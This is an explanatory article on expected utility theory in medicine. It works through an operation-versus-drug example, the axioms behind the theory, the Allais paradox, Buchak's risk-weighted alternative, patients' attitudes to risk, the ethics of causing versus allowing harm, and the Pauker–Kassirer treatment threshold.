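# Weighing expected outcomes in medical decisions: the case for it and how doctors actually decide

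## What does it mean to choose a treatment by weighing its possible effects?

Expected utility theory is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In medicine, it holds that a doctor should list the treatments open to a patient, work out the possible results of each, weight how good or bad each result would be by how likely it is, and choose the treatment with the best average result. Mathematicians and economists developed the theory for choices in general, and its medical use dates from 1959. *Many faces of rationality* (Djulbegovic and Elqayam, 2017), a review of what "rational" could mean for doctors, calls it the dominant theory of how medical decisions should be made.

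An *option* is anything the doctor could do: operate, prescribe, order a test, wait. An *outcome* is a state the patient may end up in as a result. Each outcome has a *probability*, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and the probabilities of all the outcomes of one option must add up to 1. Each outcome also has a *utility*, a number for how good or bad it is to the person affected, usually on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

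$$EU = \sum_i p_i u_i = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the *i*-th outcome and $u_i$ is its utility. Under the theory, the doctor should choose the option with the highest $EU$.

Suppose that a patient has a disease for which there is an operation and a drug. The operation restores nine patients in ten to full health and kills the tenth. The drug kills nobody and cures nobody. Everyone who takes it lives on with some symptoms and side effects, in a state that this patient puts at 0.85. (How anyone arrives at a figure like 0.85 is a large subject of its own.)

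- Operation: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- Drug: 1 × 0.85 = 0.85

The operation has the higher expected utility, 0.90. That figure describes the operation before anyone knows how it will go; the patient will end up at either 1 or 0. If 100 such patients have the operation, about 90 will recover and 10 will die. If all 100 take the drug, all of them will live in somewhat poor health. Under the theory, the operation is the better choice, which is one of the points people dispute.

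The operation is only slightly better than the drug, and its advantage depends on the patient as well as the surgeon. If the survival rate were 85 percent instead of 90, the two options would tie. A patient who minded the symptoms less, and rated life on the drug at 0.95, should take the drug. So the right choice can differ between two people with the same disease and the same surgeon. But the doctor doesn't need to know every number exactly. If the true survival rate is anywhere between 87 and 95 percent, the original patient should still have the operation. Analysts routinely check this by redoing the calculation with each number at the ends of its plausible range, a method called sensitivity analysis.

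The formula needs probabilities. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978), an early review of the subject, classified decisions by how much the decision-maker knows. If each option has a single known outcome, no weighting is needed. If the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, the outcomes can't be weighted, and Albert called this a decision under ignorance. Albert thought most medical problems fall in between, with the doctor knowing the options and the range of outcomes and having a good or rough estimate of the probabilities. But Albert also noted that the theory assumes the doctor has listed every option and every outcome, which is impossible for many medical problems.

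### Doing nothing is an option too

Giving no treatment is also a choice, and its expected utility is calculated the same way as that of any treatment. Suppose that the disease in the example, if untreated, clears up in half of patients and leaves the rest at a utility of 0.6. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, a little worse than the drug. If the disease cleared up in four out of five patients, the figure would be 0.92, and doing nothing would be better than operating or prescribing the drug.

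How much a treatment can help also depends on how the disease would progress without it. Casali, Licitra and colleagues (2026), in *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*, give the example of drug therapy after cancer surgery that cuts the risk of relapse by a fifth. This lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for a patient whose risk with surgery alone is 50 percent, but by only 1 point for a patient whose risk is 5 percent, with much the same side effects. Casali and colleagues point out that doctors commonly make the mistake of quoting only the "20 percent reduction" to both patients.

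Waiting differs from doing nothing because it keeps other options open. The patient in the example could wait and have the operation only if the disease has not cleared up. If the delay does no damage and the extra months of illness count for little, the expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95, which is higher than for operating today. If the disease becomes untreatable in the meantime, the half of patients who don't recover stay at 0.6, and the expected utility of waiting is only 0.80. Oncologists face this choice with slow-growing cancers, including many prostate cancers. Watching such a tumor spares the patient the harms of treatment, perhaps for life, but treatment may then come too late.

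Doctors in the United Kingdom have a professional duty to give patients clear information about the potential benefits and the risks of harm of each option, "including the option to take no action". The General Medical Council, which regulates them, sets out this duty in *Decision making and consent*. The guidance also tells doctors to find out what matters to the patient and which risks the patient would accept to get a result. In the language of the theory, these are questions about probabilities and utilities, although the guidance doesn't require doctors to multiply them.

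Treating and not treating can both be wrong, and researchers have a name for each error. *Overuse* is care whose expected harm exceeds its benefit, and *underuse* is withholding care whose expected benefit exceeds its harm. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, add the condition that a fully informed patient would not have wanted the overused care, or would have wanted the withheld care.

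### Good decisions with bad results

If the patient in the example has the operation and dies, the decision to operate was still the better one, given what everyone knew at the time. Decision theorists consider this a basic point. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds rather than by how it turned out. Nor does a good outcome make a decision good. Bratvold and Kjosavik (2022), in *I would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong*, an editorial for general practitioners, give the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely but still made a bad decision. Their medical example is a doctor who rightly avoids wasteful scans and will occasionally miss something important as a result.

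People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate a series of medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. In both versions, the operation offered more expected years of life than going without it. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, the expected gain is 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years with the operation, against 10 without it.

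Only twenty students took part, and each rated both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was wider, with ratings of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Most participants thought the outcome *should* count in judging the decision. Only 44 leaned toward saying it should not, and they still gave higher ratings after a success.

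Outside the laboratory, it is often reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that when an observer does not know what the doctor knew, a death is some evidence that the doctor overlooked something, which is why they told their students the odds. Djulbegovic and Elqayam note that better decisions should on the whole lead to better outcomes, so results do become informative over many patients. But one death cannot show that the surgeon was wrong to operate. Djulbegovic and Elqayam raise the same point against American plans to tie half of physicians' pay to quality measures that include patients' outcomes, which physicians do not control.

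### How people should decide, how they do, and what would help

Everything so far has been *normative*: about how people should decide. Whether doctors and patients do decide this way is a *descriptive* question, and observation and experiment have to answer it. A *prescriptive* question asks what would help people decide better, given the minds and the time they have. In the case of the operation and the drug, the theory's verdict for the operation is normative. A survey that found most surgeons recommending the drug would be descriptive. A trial of a chart showing patients 90 survivors and 10 deaths would be prescriptive. (Older writers draw the lines differently. Albert uses "prescriptive" and "normative" as two words for one thing.)

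The distinction matters because evidence that answers one kind of question may not answer another. Djulbegovic and Elqayam describe normative theories as mathematical abstractions that need a mathematical and philosophical defense, so no discovery about human psychology can refute them. Even if every surgeon recommended the drug, the operation would still have the higher expected utility. But this doesn't mean that surgeons should calculate expected utility in the clinic. That depends on whether the calculations would improve their choices, which requires evidence about how people reason.

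*Decision analysis* is the formal method of listing options, outcomes, probabilities and utilities and comparing expected utilities. It usually uses a decision tree, which Casali and colleagues explain step by step. A square marks a point where the doctor chooses, with one branch for each option. A circle marks a point where chance determines what happens, with a branch and a probability for each possibility. Each path ends in an outcome and its utility. The analyst works backward from these outcomes to the root, replacing each circle with its expected utility and each square with the value of its best branch. For the waiting strategy above, this meant calculating the value of the later operation (0.90) before the value of waiting (0.95). An analyst can also leave the utilities out. The tree then gives only the probability of each outcome under each option, and the patient weighs them directly.

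*Evidence-based medicine* is the practice of basing care on the most trustworthy available research, together with clinical expertise and patients' values. Eddy (2011), in *The Origins of Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes how it changed physicians' decisions over some 40 years. They used to recommend a treatment if they believed that patients would benefit, and now they first ask what the evidence is. Djulbegovic and Elqayam class it, too, as a normative theory, but one about what to believe. Better research should give estimates closer to the truth, so acting on well-conducted randomized trials is more rational than acting on observational studies, other things being equal.

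Evidence-based medicine and decision analysis fit together fairly naturally. A good trial can show that an operation kills one patient in ten, but not whether this patient should accept that risk to be rid of these symptoms. Djulbegovic and Elqayam complain that evidence-based medicine still has no coherent theory of how to get from evidence to a decision. Decision analysis is one possible way to do so, and *What is a clinical decision analysis study?* (Aleem, Schemitsch and Hanson, 2008) presents it to surgeons as a tool for applying evidence-based medicine, with probabilities from the published literature.

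### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than the mathematics. Albert traces it to the Port-Royal school, a circle of French religious thinkers whose logic book appeared in 1662. They held that to judge what to do, one must consider the good and the evil and also the probability of each. Two later developments made this exact. Probability came to cover confidence in a single event, such as rain tomorrow, as well as the long-run frequencies of dice. Thinkers also began to distinguish a thing's value to a person, or utility, from its price, since $100 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern combined probability and utility into one theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

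The idea reached medicine in July 1959, when Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science*, set out how logic, probability and "value theory" could clarify the way physicians reason. Fieschi and Gouvernet summarize the procedure in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*. The doctor first uses logic to find every diagnosis compatible with the symptoms. The doctor then calculates the probability of each diagnosis with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. For cases where the physician cannot supply probabilities, Ledley and Lusted used maximin, a rule from game theory that judges each option by its worst possible result. In the example above, maximin would pick the drug, because the operation's worst possible result is death. The scheme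 suited only a patient with one illness, whose symptoms were simply present or absent and all known at the start.

Clinicians took up the approach in earnest in the 1970s. Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973), in *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, argued that sound judgment requires both knowing facts and being able to combine them, and that medical schools taught the facts but made little formal effort to teach the skill of combining them. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied the method to deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have the disease. Their work led to the treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. Researchers founded the Society for Medical Decision Making in 1979. *Clinical Decision Analysis*, a textbook by Milton Weinstein, Harvey Fineberg and others, followed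 in 1980. Elstein, a scholar of medical reasoning, says it remained the standard for 20 years.

Since then, health economists have used decision analysis widely to compare costs and effects, and the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on screening, has used it to compare tests for colorectal cancer. But Casali and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had still not reached the bedside, where Schwartz and colleagues wanted it used.

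## Why should a doctor choose the option with the best expected outcome?

A doctor could choose between treatments without averaging their outcomes. The doctor could go by the worst possible result, a rule called maximin, and prescribe the drug. Or the doctor could go by the most likely result, and operate even if 49 patients in 100 died. So defenders of expected utility need to explain why the doctor should weight the value of every outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses theorems showing that people with consistent preferences already choose this way, and statistical arguments about the long run. Another argument, especially important in medicine, is that every choice, including doing nothing, risks an error, and the doctor has to take into account the harm that error would do.

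### Consistent preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from preferences instead of numbers. Preference is a comparative attitude: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as comparing options by how desirable or choice-worthy they are. In medicine the options are treatments, and the theorem assumes that the probabilities of their outcomes are known, which they often aren't. It applies to any patient whose preferences meet four conditions:

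- *Completeness*: given any two treatments, the patient prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a patient who prefers surgery to radiotherapy, and radiotherapy to waiting, also prefers surgery to waiting.
- *Continuity*: if the patient ranks full health above chronic pain and chronic pain above death, then some gamble between full health and death is exactly as good, to this patient, as living with the pain.
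- *Independence*: if the patient prefers one treatment to another, mixing both with the same chance of the same third outcome does not reverse the preference.

Independence is easiest to see when waiting is an option. Suppose the disease clears up by itself in half of patients and waiting does no harm. A patient who prefers the operation to the drug should then also prefer the plan "wait, and operate if the disease persists" to "wait, and take the drug if the disease persists". The two plans differ only if the disease persists, and in that case the patient prefers the operation.

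Under these conditions, the theorem proves that there is a utility $u$ for each outcome such that the patient prefers treatment $A$ to treatment $B$ exactly when $A$ has the higher expected utility:

$$A \succ B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under $A$ and under $B$. The proof sets the utility of full health at 1 and of death at 0. By continuity, each state in between is exactly as good as some gamble between full health and death. The utility of the state is the chance of full health in that gamble, which is 0.85 for life on the drug. By independence, one can replace every outcome of every treatment with its matching gamble without changing the patient's preferences. Each treatment is then a gamble between full health and death, with an overall chance of full health of $\sum p_i u_i$. The operation offers a chance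 of 0.90 and the drug the equivalent of 0.85, so the patient, who prefers the better chance, prefers the operation.

Nobody disputes the theorem as mathematics, but it doesn't prove that anyone ought to meet the four conditions. Djulbegovic and Elqayam say that expected utility theory is arguably the only theory of choice that satisfies all the mathematical axioms of rational decision-making. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the theory follows from those same axioms. People who reject the theory usually reject an axiom.

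The theorem also doesn't determine what a patient should want. Someone who would rather lose a leg than a finger can satisfy all four conditions. Nobody has to calculate, only to choose as if they had. The theorem applies to one person's preferences at a time. If two patients both put life on the drug at 0.85, the drug still may not do them equal good, so the theorem doesn't justify adding one patient's utility to another's.

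Of these conditions, transitivity is hard to give up, since a patient who preferred surgery to radiotherapy, radiotherapy to waiting and waiting to surgery could never settle on an option. Completeness is easier to doubt, because a patient may have no view about whether keeping the ability to speak is worth giving up three years of life, and that isn't obviously irrational. Continuity fits how people act. They will accept the tiny risk of a fatal crash when they drive to a pharmacy for aspirin, even though most say that no risk of death is worth taking to cure a headache. Most of the serious dispute is about independence.

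### The long run

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients like the one in the example. Operating on all of them yields 90 units of utility on average, while giving them all the drug yields 85. The drug would do better only if at least 16 patients died instead of the expected 10, which has about a 4 percent chance of happening. With 1,000 patients, the chance that the drug would do better is less than one in a million. A doctor who follows the rule throughout a career will almost certainly get a larger total than one who doesn't.

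But each patient has the operation only once, and the surgeon's average doesn't help the ten who die. *Why some health policies don't make sense at the bedside* (1995), by David Asch and John Hershey, makes this objection to decision analysis in general. Such analyses add up benefits and burdens across different people, so the risk to the whole population looks small, as it does in a diversified portfolio of stocks or a herd of cattle. That is fine for an investor who cares about the portfolio or a farmer who cares about the herd, but not for someone who cares about each animal. Asch and Hershey conclude that these analyses can make a strategy seem less risky than it is for an individual patient.

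Calculating the total also requires adding up different people's utilities. Compared with the drug, the operation gives 90 patients a gain of 0.15 each, or 13.5 in all, while ten patients lose 0.85 each, or 8.5 in all. The sum favors operating, but the 90 who gain cannot compensate the ten who lose. If one patient faced many small gambles, such as whether to take an antibiotic for each of a series of minor infections, the gains and losses would fall on the same person and the argument would be much stronger. It is weakest for a single gamble with death, because a patient who dies cannot make up the loss in later gambles.

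In 1990, the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky studied whether doctors treat one patient differently from many. Michael Lewis recounts in Nautilus that Tversky had described a bet, devised by the economist Paul Samuelson, with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Most people decline to play once but agree to play 100 times. Tversky asked Redelmeier for a medical analogy, and Redelmeier thought of the doctor who sees the same illness again and again.

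Redelmeier and Tversky asked some participants to decide about an individual patient and others to decide about a group of comparable patients. Physicians considering an individual were more likely to order an additional test and less likely to ask about organ donation. Students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for a blood condition to one woman than to many, the reverse of what Samuelson's bet would suggest. When critics wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Redelmeier and Tversky replied that it was "odd to endorse a treatment for every case and reject it in general", and that this was more than the familiar conflict between the patient and society, because the same physician held both views.

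The finding about the blood condition was not reproduced in a later experiment. Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) presented the scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*. The strength of the jurors' recommendations did not differ significantly between the individual and the group. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw a reworded set of responses recommended the treatment more often for the group, the opposite of the original result. The researchers concluded that the reported differences are not robust. They did not retest what physicians do about extra tests or organ donation, but other experiments on medication and vaccines that included doctors have also found no clear difference.

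Even if the original result were reliable, it would show only that some doctors were inconsistent, not that doctors should maximize expected utility. A surgeon who gave the drug to every patient and also recommended it as hospital policy would be consistent.

### Every choice risks an error

A doctor deciding whether to give a risky treatment is choosing which error to risk, even if withholding it can feel like avoiding error. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, illustrates this with two invented diseases. The doctor can't tell whether a patient has "examplitis", which is mostly harmless, or "caseopathy", which is severely disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis, and has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it. The doctor can err by treating a patient who has examplitis (a false positive) or by withholding treatment from one who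 has caseopathy (a false negative).

Suppose one such patient in five has caseopathy, untreated caseopathy has a utility of 0.4, and life with the side effects has a utility of 0.95. Treating gives a utility of 0.95 whichever disease the patient has. Withholding treatment gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Out of 100 patients, a doctor who treats them all inflicts needless side effects on 80, and a doctor who treats none leaves 20 disabled. Without a test that can tell the diseases apart, no policy avoids both harms. The maxim "first, do no harm" is no help if the doctor applies it only to the 80 and ignores the 20.

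Djulbegovic and Elqayam hold that a rational decision takes into account the consequences of both kinds of error. This is a persuasive argument against considering only one kind. But it doesn't show that doctors should combine the consequences by multiplying each by its probability and adding the results. A rule that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes would also take both kinds of error into account.

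### Paying for certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the theory at this point in 1953. His puzzle used sums of money, but it works just as well with years of life. A patient first has to choose between two treatments:

- Treatment A: 10 more years of life for certain.
- Treatment B: an 89 percent chance of 10 years, a 10 percent chance of 25 years and a 1 percent chance of immediate death.

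A much sicker patient has a different choice:

- Treatment C: an 11 percent chance of 10 years and an 89 percent chance of immediate death.
- Treatment D: a 10 percent chance of 25 years and a 90 percent chance of immediate death.

Many people would choose A in the first case, to be sure of the ten years, and D in the second, where death is likely anyway and the difference between 10 and 11 percent seems trivial. No utilities can make both choices maximize expected utility. With death at 0, preferring A to B means that

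$$u(10) > 0.89\,u(10) + 0.10\,u(25), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(10) > 0.10\,u(25)$$

and preferring D to C means that $0.10\,u(25) > 0.11\,u(10)$. The two contradict each other. The condition that fails is independence. The two pairs differ only in an 89 percent chance of something that is the same for both treatments in the pair: ten years of life in the first and death in the second.

Defenders of the theory consider the pattern a mistake, like an optical illusion. Leonard Savage, who developed his own version of expected utility theory, gave the answers Allais expected when he first met the puzzle, and then changed one of them on reflection. Others think the pattern makes sense. Treatment A removes every chance of dying today, and a patient may reasonably care about that over and above the one percentage point. (Part of the attraction may be fear of regret, which raises separate questions.)

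The philosopher Lara Buchak has turned this second view into a formal theory, risk-weighted expected utility. The ordinary theory has two ingredients, probabilities and utilities. Buchak adds a function $r$ that describes how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. To use it, list the outcomes from worst to best, start with the utility of the worst, and add each step up, weighted by $r$ of the probability of getting at least that far:

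$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the *i*-th. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability, and the person is averse to risk. For the operation and the drug:

- Operation: 0 + 0.9² × (1 − 0) = 0.81
- Drug: 0.85

The drug now ranks higher. This patient would have the operation only if the survival rate were above 92 percent, whereas under the ordinary theory the threshold is 85 percent. The same $r$ also yields the Allais choices if, for example, 25 years has a utility of 1 and 10 years has a utility of 0.6.

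Caution in this sense can favor treatment. Makins points out that withholding treatment is the riskier choice in the case of the two invented diseases, because it can lead to either the best or the worst result. If only one patient in 20 had caseopathy, withholding would have an expected utility of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for treating. With $r(p) = p^2$, the value of withholding falls to 0.94, so the cautious patient takes the treatment.

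Some people instead give extra weight to small chances of a great improvement. Buchak's *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (2016) considers early studies of possible HIV cures, some of which seem to offer participants more medical risk than benefit. Buchak uses recent decision theory to explain why people might rationally take part, and questions whether research ethics should assume that participants maximize expected utility. Suppose that a volunteer's present health has a utility of 0.80, and that a study offers a 4 percent chance of a cure, with a utility of 1, and otherwise leaves the volunteer at 0.77. The expected utility of joining is 0.779, slightly less than the 0.80 from staying out. But a volunteer who weights the chance of a cure by $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$ would value joining at 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.816, which is more than 0.80.

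Buchak's theory also makes sense of a doctor who decides one way for a patient and another for a group. With $r(p) = p^2$, one operation is worth 0.81, less than the drug. But the average result of 100 operations is unlikely to be far from 0.90, and a hospital that applied the same $r$ to that average would value it at about 0.88, more than the drug. The hospital would therefore favor a policy of operating, even though each of its patients would refuse the operation. Redelmeier and Tversky would find this odd. Asch and Hershey would expect roughly this result, because the average doesn't show the risk that each patient runs.

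### Do the utilities already include the risk?

The standard reply is that Buchak's patient has counted the risk twice. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a utility of 0.85 for life on the drug means that the patient is indifferent between the drug and a gamble with an 85 percent chance of full health and a 15 percent chance of death. Someone who dreads gambling with death would have demanded better odds, which would have given the drug a higher utility. So the 0.85 already reflects the fear of risk, and squaring the 0.9 counts it again.

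This objection to the calculation above is right if the 0.85 came from a question about gambles. A patient with $r(p) = p^2$ who gave that answer would have a utility of 0.85² = 0.72 on Buchak's scale. The operation, at 0.81, would then beat the drug, as the ordinary theory says. If the patient had instead chosen 0.85 by, for instance, marking a point on a line from death to full health, the number might not reflect the patient's attitude to risk at all, and then the original comparison, 0.81 against 0.85, would stand. A doctor can't apply either theory properly without knowing how the utilities were obtained.

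But the reply doesn't dispose of Allais, because there no single set of utilities works, whatever they contain. The waiting example shows the same thing. Take a patient with $r(p) = p^2$ whose utility for life on the drug, on Buchak's scale, really is 0.85:

| Choice | Operation | Drug | This patient prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat today | 0.81 | 0.85 | Drug |
| Wait, then treat if the disease persists | 0.90 | 0.89 | Operation |

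The plan to wait and then operate leads to full health 95 percent of the time and to death 5 percent of the time, so its value is 0.95², or 0.90. The plan to wait and then take the drug has a value of 0.85 + 0.5² × 0.15, or 0.89. In the ordinary theory, no single utility for life on the drug can justify both choosing the drug today, which requires a utility above 0.90, and choosing the operation as part of a plan, which requires one below 0.90.

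The example also shows an uncomfortable consequence of such preferences. The patient plans to wait, and to have the operation if the disease persists. Half the time it does persist, and the patient then faces the choice in the first row of the table and takes the drug. So the patient abandons the plan without having learned anything unexpected, and in effect follows the plan that looked worse at the start. A defender of Buchak can answer that the two situations are different, since the risk of death was 5 percent when the patient made the plan and is 10 percent now. Or the patient could foresee the change of mind and take it into account. Neither answer is absurd, but if the first is right, the patient's stated plans are a poor guide for the doctor to what the patient will want later.

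Decision theorists have not settled whether rationality permits aversion to risk. Makins sees a growing consensus that it does, but notes that many people still consider some of the resulting patterns of preference irrational. The theorem is a strong argument for expected utility if a patient, on seeing a conflict like the one in the table, wants to remove it, but a weak one if the patient is content with the conflict. The disagreement matters less in practice than in philosophy, because the theories make different recommendations only when the options are fairly close. If 95 patients in 100 survived the operation, both theories would recommend it.

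### Whose attitude to risk counts?

In most decision theory, the person who chooses also lives with the result. In medicine, a surgeon who likes taking risks may be choosing for a patient who strongly prefers to avoid them. Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their clinical decisions, and argues that the patient's attitude should count instead.

The argument extends a view most doctors already accept, that the patient decides how bad a symptom or side effect is. The two usual reasons for this view are autonomy and beneficence. Autonomy is people's right to run their own lives, and a doctor who has to choose for a patient respects that right by choosing as the patient would. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good. On some accounts, a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer, while on others, preferences are just good evidence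 of what will benefit them. Makins observes that both reasons apply equally to risk. Patients' attitudes to risk help determine what they would choose, and their preferences about risk are as good a guide to their well-being as their preferences about symptoms.

Buchak's theory makes it harder to argue that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. In the theory, an attitude to risk is part of how a person pursues what they want, rather than a belief or a desire. Some people write lists of pros and cons and others go with their gut, but few people would say a doctor should copy a patient's habits of that kind. Makins also describes a patient who always plays it safe but wishes they didn't, because they have missed out on many good things, and a habitual gambler who thinks the habit is foolish. It would be strange for a doctor to follow attitudes that the patients themselves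 reject.

Makins proposes that doctors defer to the attitude to risk that the patient endorses on reflection. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but doesn't want to want it, and few people think that giving the smoker one respects their autonomy or serves their good. In the same way, a timid patient who wants to be bolder should get the bolder treatment. This also answers Buchak's point, since people can have desires about their attitudes to risk even if those attitudes are not desires.

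This seems right as an aim for the doctor, but it is hard to put into practice. Makins notes that financial advisers and others already measure attitudes to risk, so doctors could probably learn to. Finding out which attitude a patient would endorse is harder, especially when the patient is frightened or unconscious, and a doctor who claims to know can easily become paternalistic. If a patient who is able to decide turns down the operation, the doctor shouldn't override the refusal because the patient would like to be braver. The proposal is more useful where the doctor has to choose, as with an unconscious patient, or has to decide what to recommend. In the opening example, the surgeon should therefore not present the operation's higher expected outcome, 0.90 against 0.85, as settling the matter. A patient who understands the one-in-ten risk of death, and on reflection still wants to avoid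 it, has a good reason to take the drug.

### Causing harm and allowing it

So far, a death from the operation and a death from the disease have counted as the same outcome. Many people think they differ morally, because the surgeon kills the patient in the first and fails to save the patient in the second. The philosopher Philippa Foot described two relevant cases in 1967. In one, a doctor can use a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs the whole dose or five who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. In the other, the doctor can save the five only by killing someone and making a serum from the body. Most people would refuse, although in both cases one person dies and five live. A doctor who looks only at outcomes seems to have no reason to treat the cases differently.

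In a milder form of the objection, a doctor may cause harm, but that harm counts for more than harm the doctor allows. In the opening example, compared with the drug, the operation offers an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 and an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. The drug would be the better choice if the surgeon gave the loss more than about 1.6 times as much weight as the gain.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that the patient has no reason to want this multiplier. To the patient, death on the operating table is no worse than an equally early death from the disease. A surgeon who gives it extra weight will sometimes avoid the risk of causing a death by withholding the treatment that offers the patient the best prospects. James Rachels argued for this view in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975 with a story about two men who would each inherit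 if a young cousin died. One drowns the child in the bath. The other goes in meaning to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

One pair of cases can't establish that the difference never matters, and Foot's cases still suggest that it sometimes does. But in most treatment decisions, unlike in Foot's serum case, the person who runs the risk is the one who stands to benefit, and has usually agreed to it. Few critics of consequentialism object to surgery, though cutting someone open without consent would be a serious assault. Once a patient has agreed to a one-in-ten risk of death for a cure, the surgeon has little reason to count that death as 1.6 deaths.

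An absolute ban on causing death, by contrast, conflicts with continuity, because it forbids even the smallest risk of killing, however likely the benefit. It would rule out most surgery. A ban on *deliberately* killing one person to save others would still allow that surgery, but a consequentialist who wants to keep this ban has to defend it by its effects, for example by pointing out that people would avoid hospitals that harvested patients for serum.

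Djulbegovic and Elqayam say that medical rationality has to take account of duties to individuals and patients' rights, as well as the good of society. For example, by the figures they cite, screening 1,000 women over 50 for breast cancer every year for ten years prevents one death but leads to 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals. The women who lose a breast unnecessarily are not the woman whose life is saved. But nobody knows before the screening who will be helped or harmed, and each woman can decide whether she accepts the odds. Djulbegovic and Elqayam think there is no right or wrong answer, and that some women will accept the harms and others won't.

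A small child who gives bone marrow to a sick brother or sister can't give this kind of consent and gains nothing medically. The two children's combined expected utility may be much higher with the transplant, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about one person's preferences, so adding utilities across people requires a separate moral argument.

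## How likely must a disease be before treating or testing is worthwhile?

In Makins's example of the two invented diseases, the doctor should treat everyone if 20 percent of patients have caseopathy, and nobody if only 5 percent do. The two policies are equally good at some point between those figures, called the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a general formula for it in 1975.

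### The treatment threshold

A patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor either treats or doesn't. That makes four possible outcomes, each with its own utility. The figures in brackets are for caseopathy.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | $U_1$ (0.95) | $U_2$ (0.95) |
| Not treated | $U_3$ (0.40) | $U_4$ (1.00) |

The *benefit* of treatment, $B$, is the utility it adds for a patient who has the disease. Its *harm*, $H$, is the utility it costs a patient who doesn't:

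$$B = U_1 - U_3 \qquad H = U_4 - U_2$$

If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected utilities of the two options are

$$EU(\text{treat}) = pU_1 + (1-p)U_2$$
$$EU(\text{don't treat}) = pU_3 + (1-p)U_4$$

and the first minus the second is

$$pB - (1-p)H$$

Treatment is worthwhile when this difference is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for $p$ gives the treatment threshold:

$$p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{H}{H+B} = \frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

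For caseopathy, $B$ is 0.55 and $H$ is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05/0.60, or 8.3 percent. The doctor should treat if more than one patient in twelve has it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If a treatment does nine times as much good to a patient with the disease as it does harm to one without it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Among ten patients with that probability of disease, on average one gains 9 units and nine lose 1 unit each, so the total benefit equals the total harm. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for people who assess medical tests, suggests that the threshold may be below 10 percent for a safe and effective treatment such as antibiotics for pneumonia. For the same treatment, the threshold is lower for sicker patients, who have more to lose if the doctor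 withholds it, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) note in their review of thresholds for tuberculosis.

Sensitivity analysis can also be applied to the treatment threshold. If the benefit is between 5 and 20 times the harm, the threshold is between 5 and 17 percent, so a patient with a 30 percent chance of disease should have the treatment wherever in that range the threshold falls.

In 1999 Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, listed the assumptions behind the model. The patient has one possible illness, it has a well-defined, effective treatment, and the side effects are the same whether or not the patient has the illness. The last assumption is easy to mishandle, because it means the harm from side effects must be subtracted from the benefit of the cure to get $B$. Curing caseopathy is worth 0.60 and the side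 effects do 0.05 of harm, so $B$ is 0.55. Using 0.60 instead would give a threshold of 7.7 percent, which is too low.

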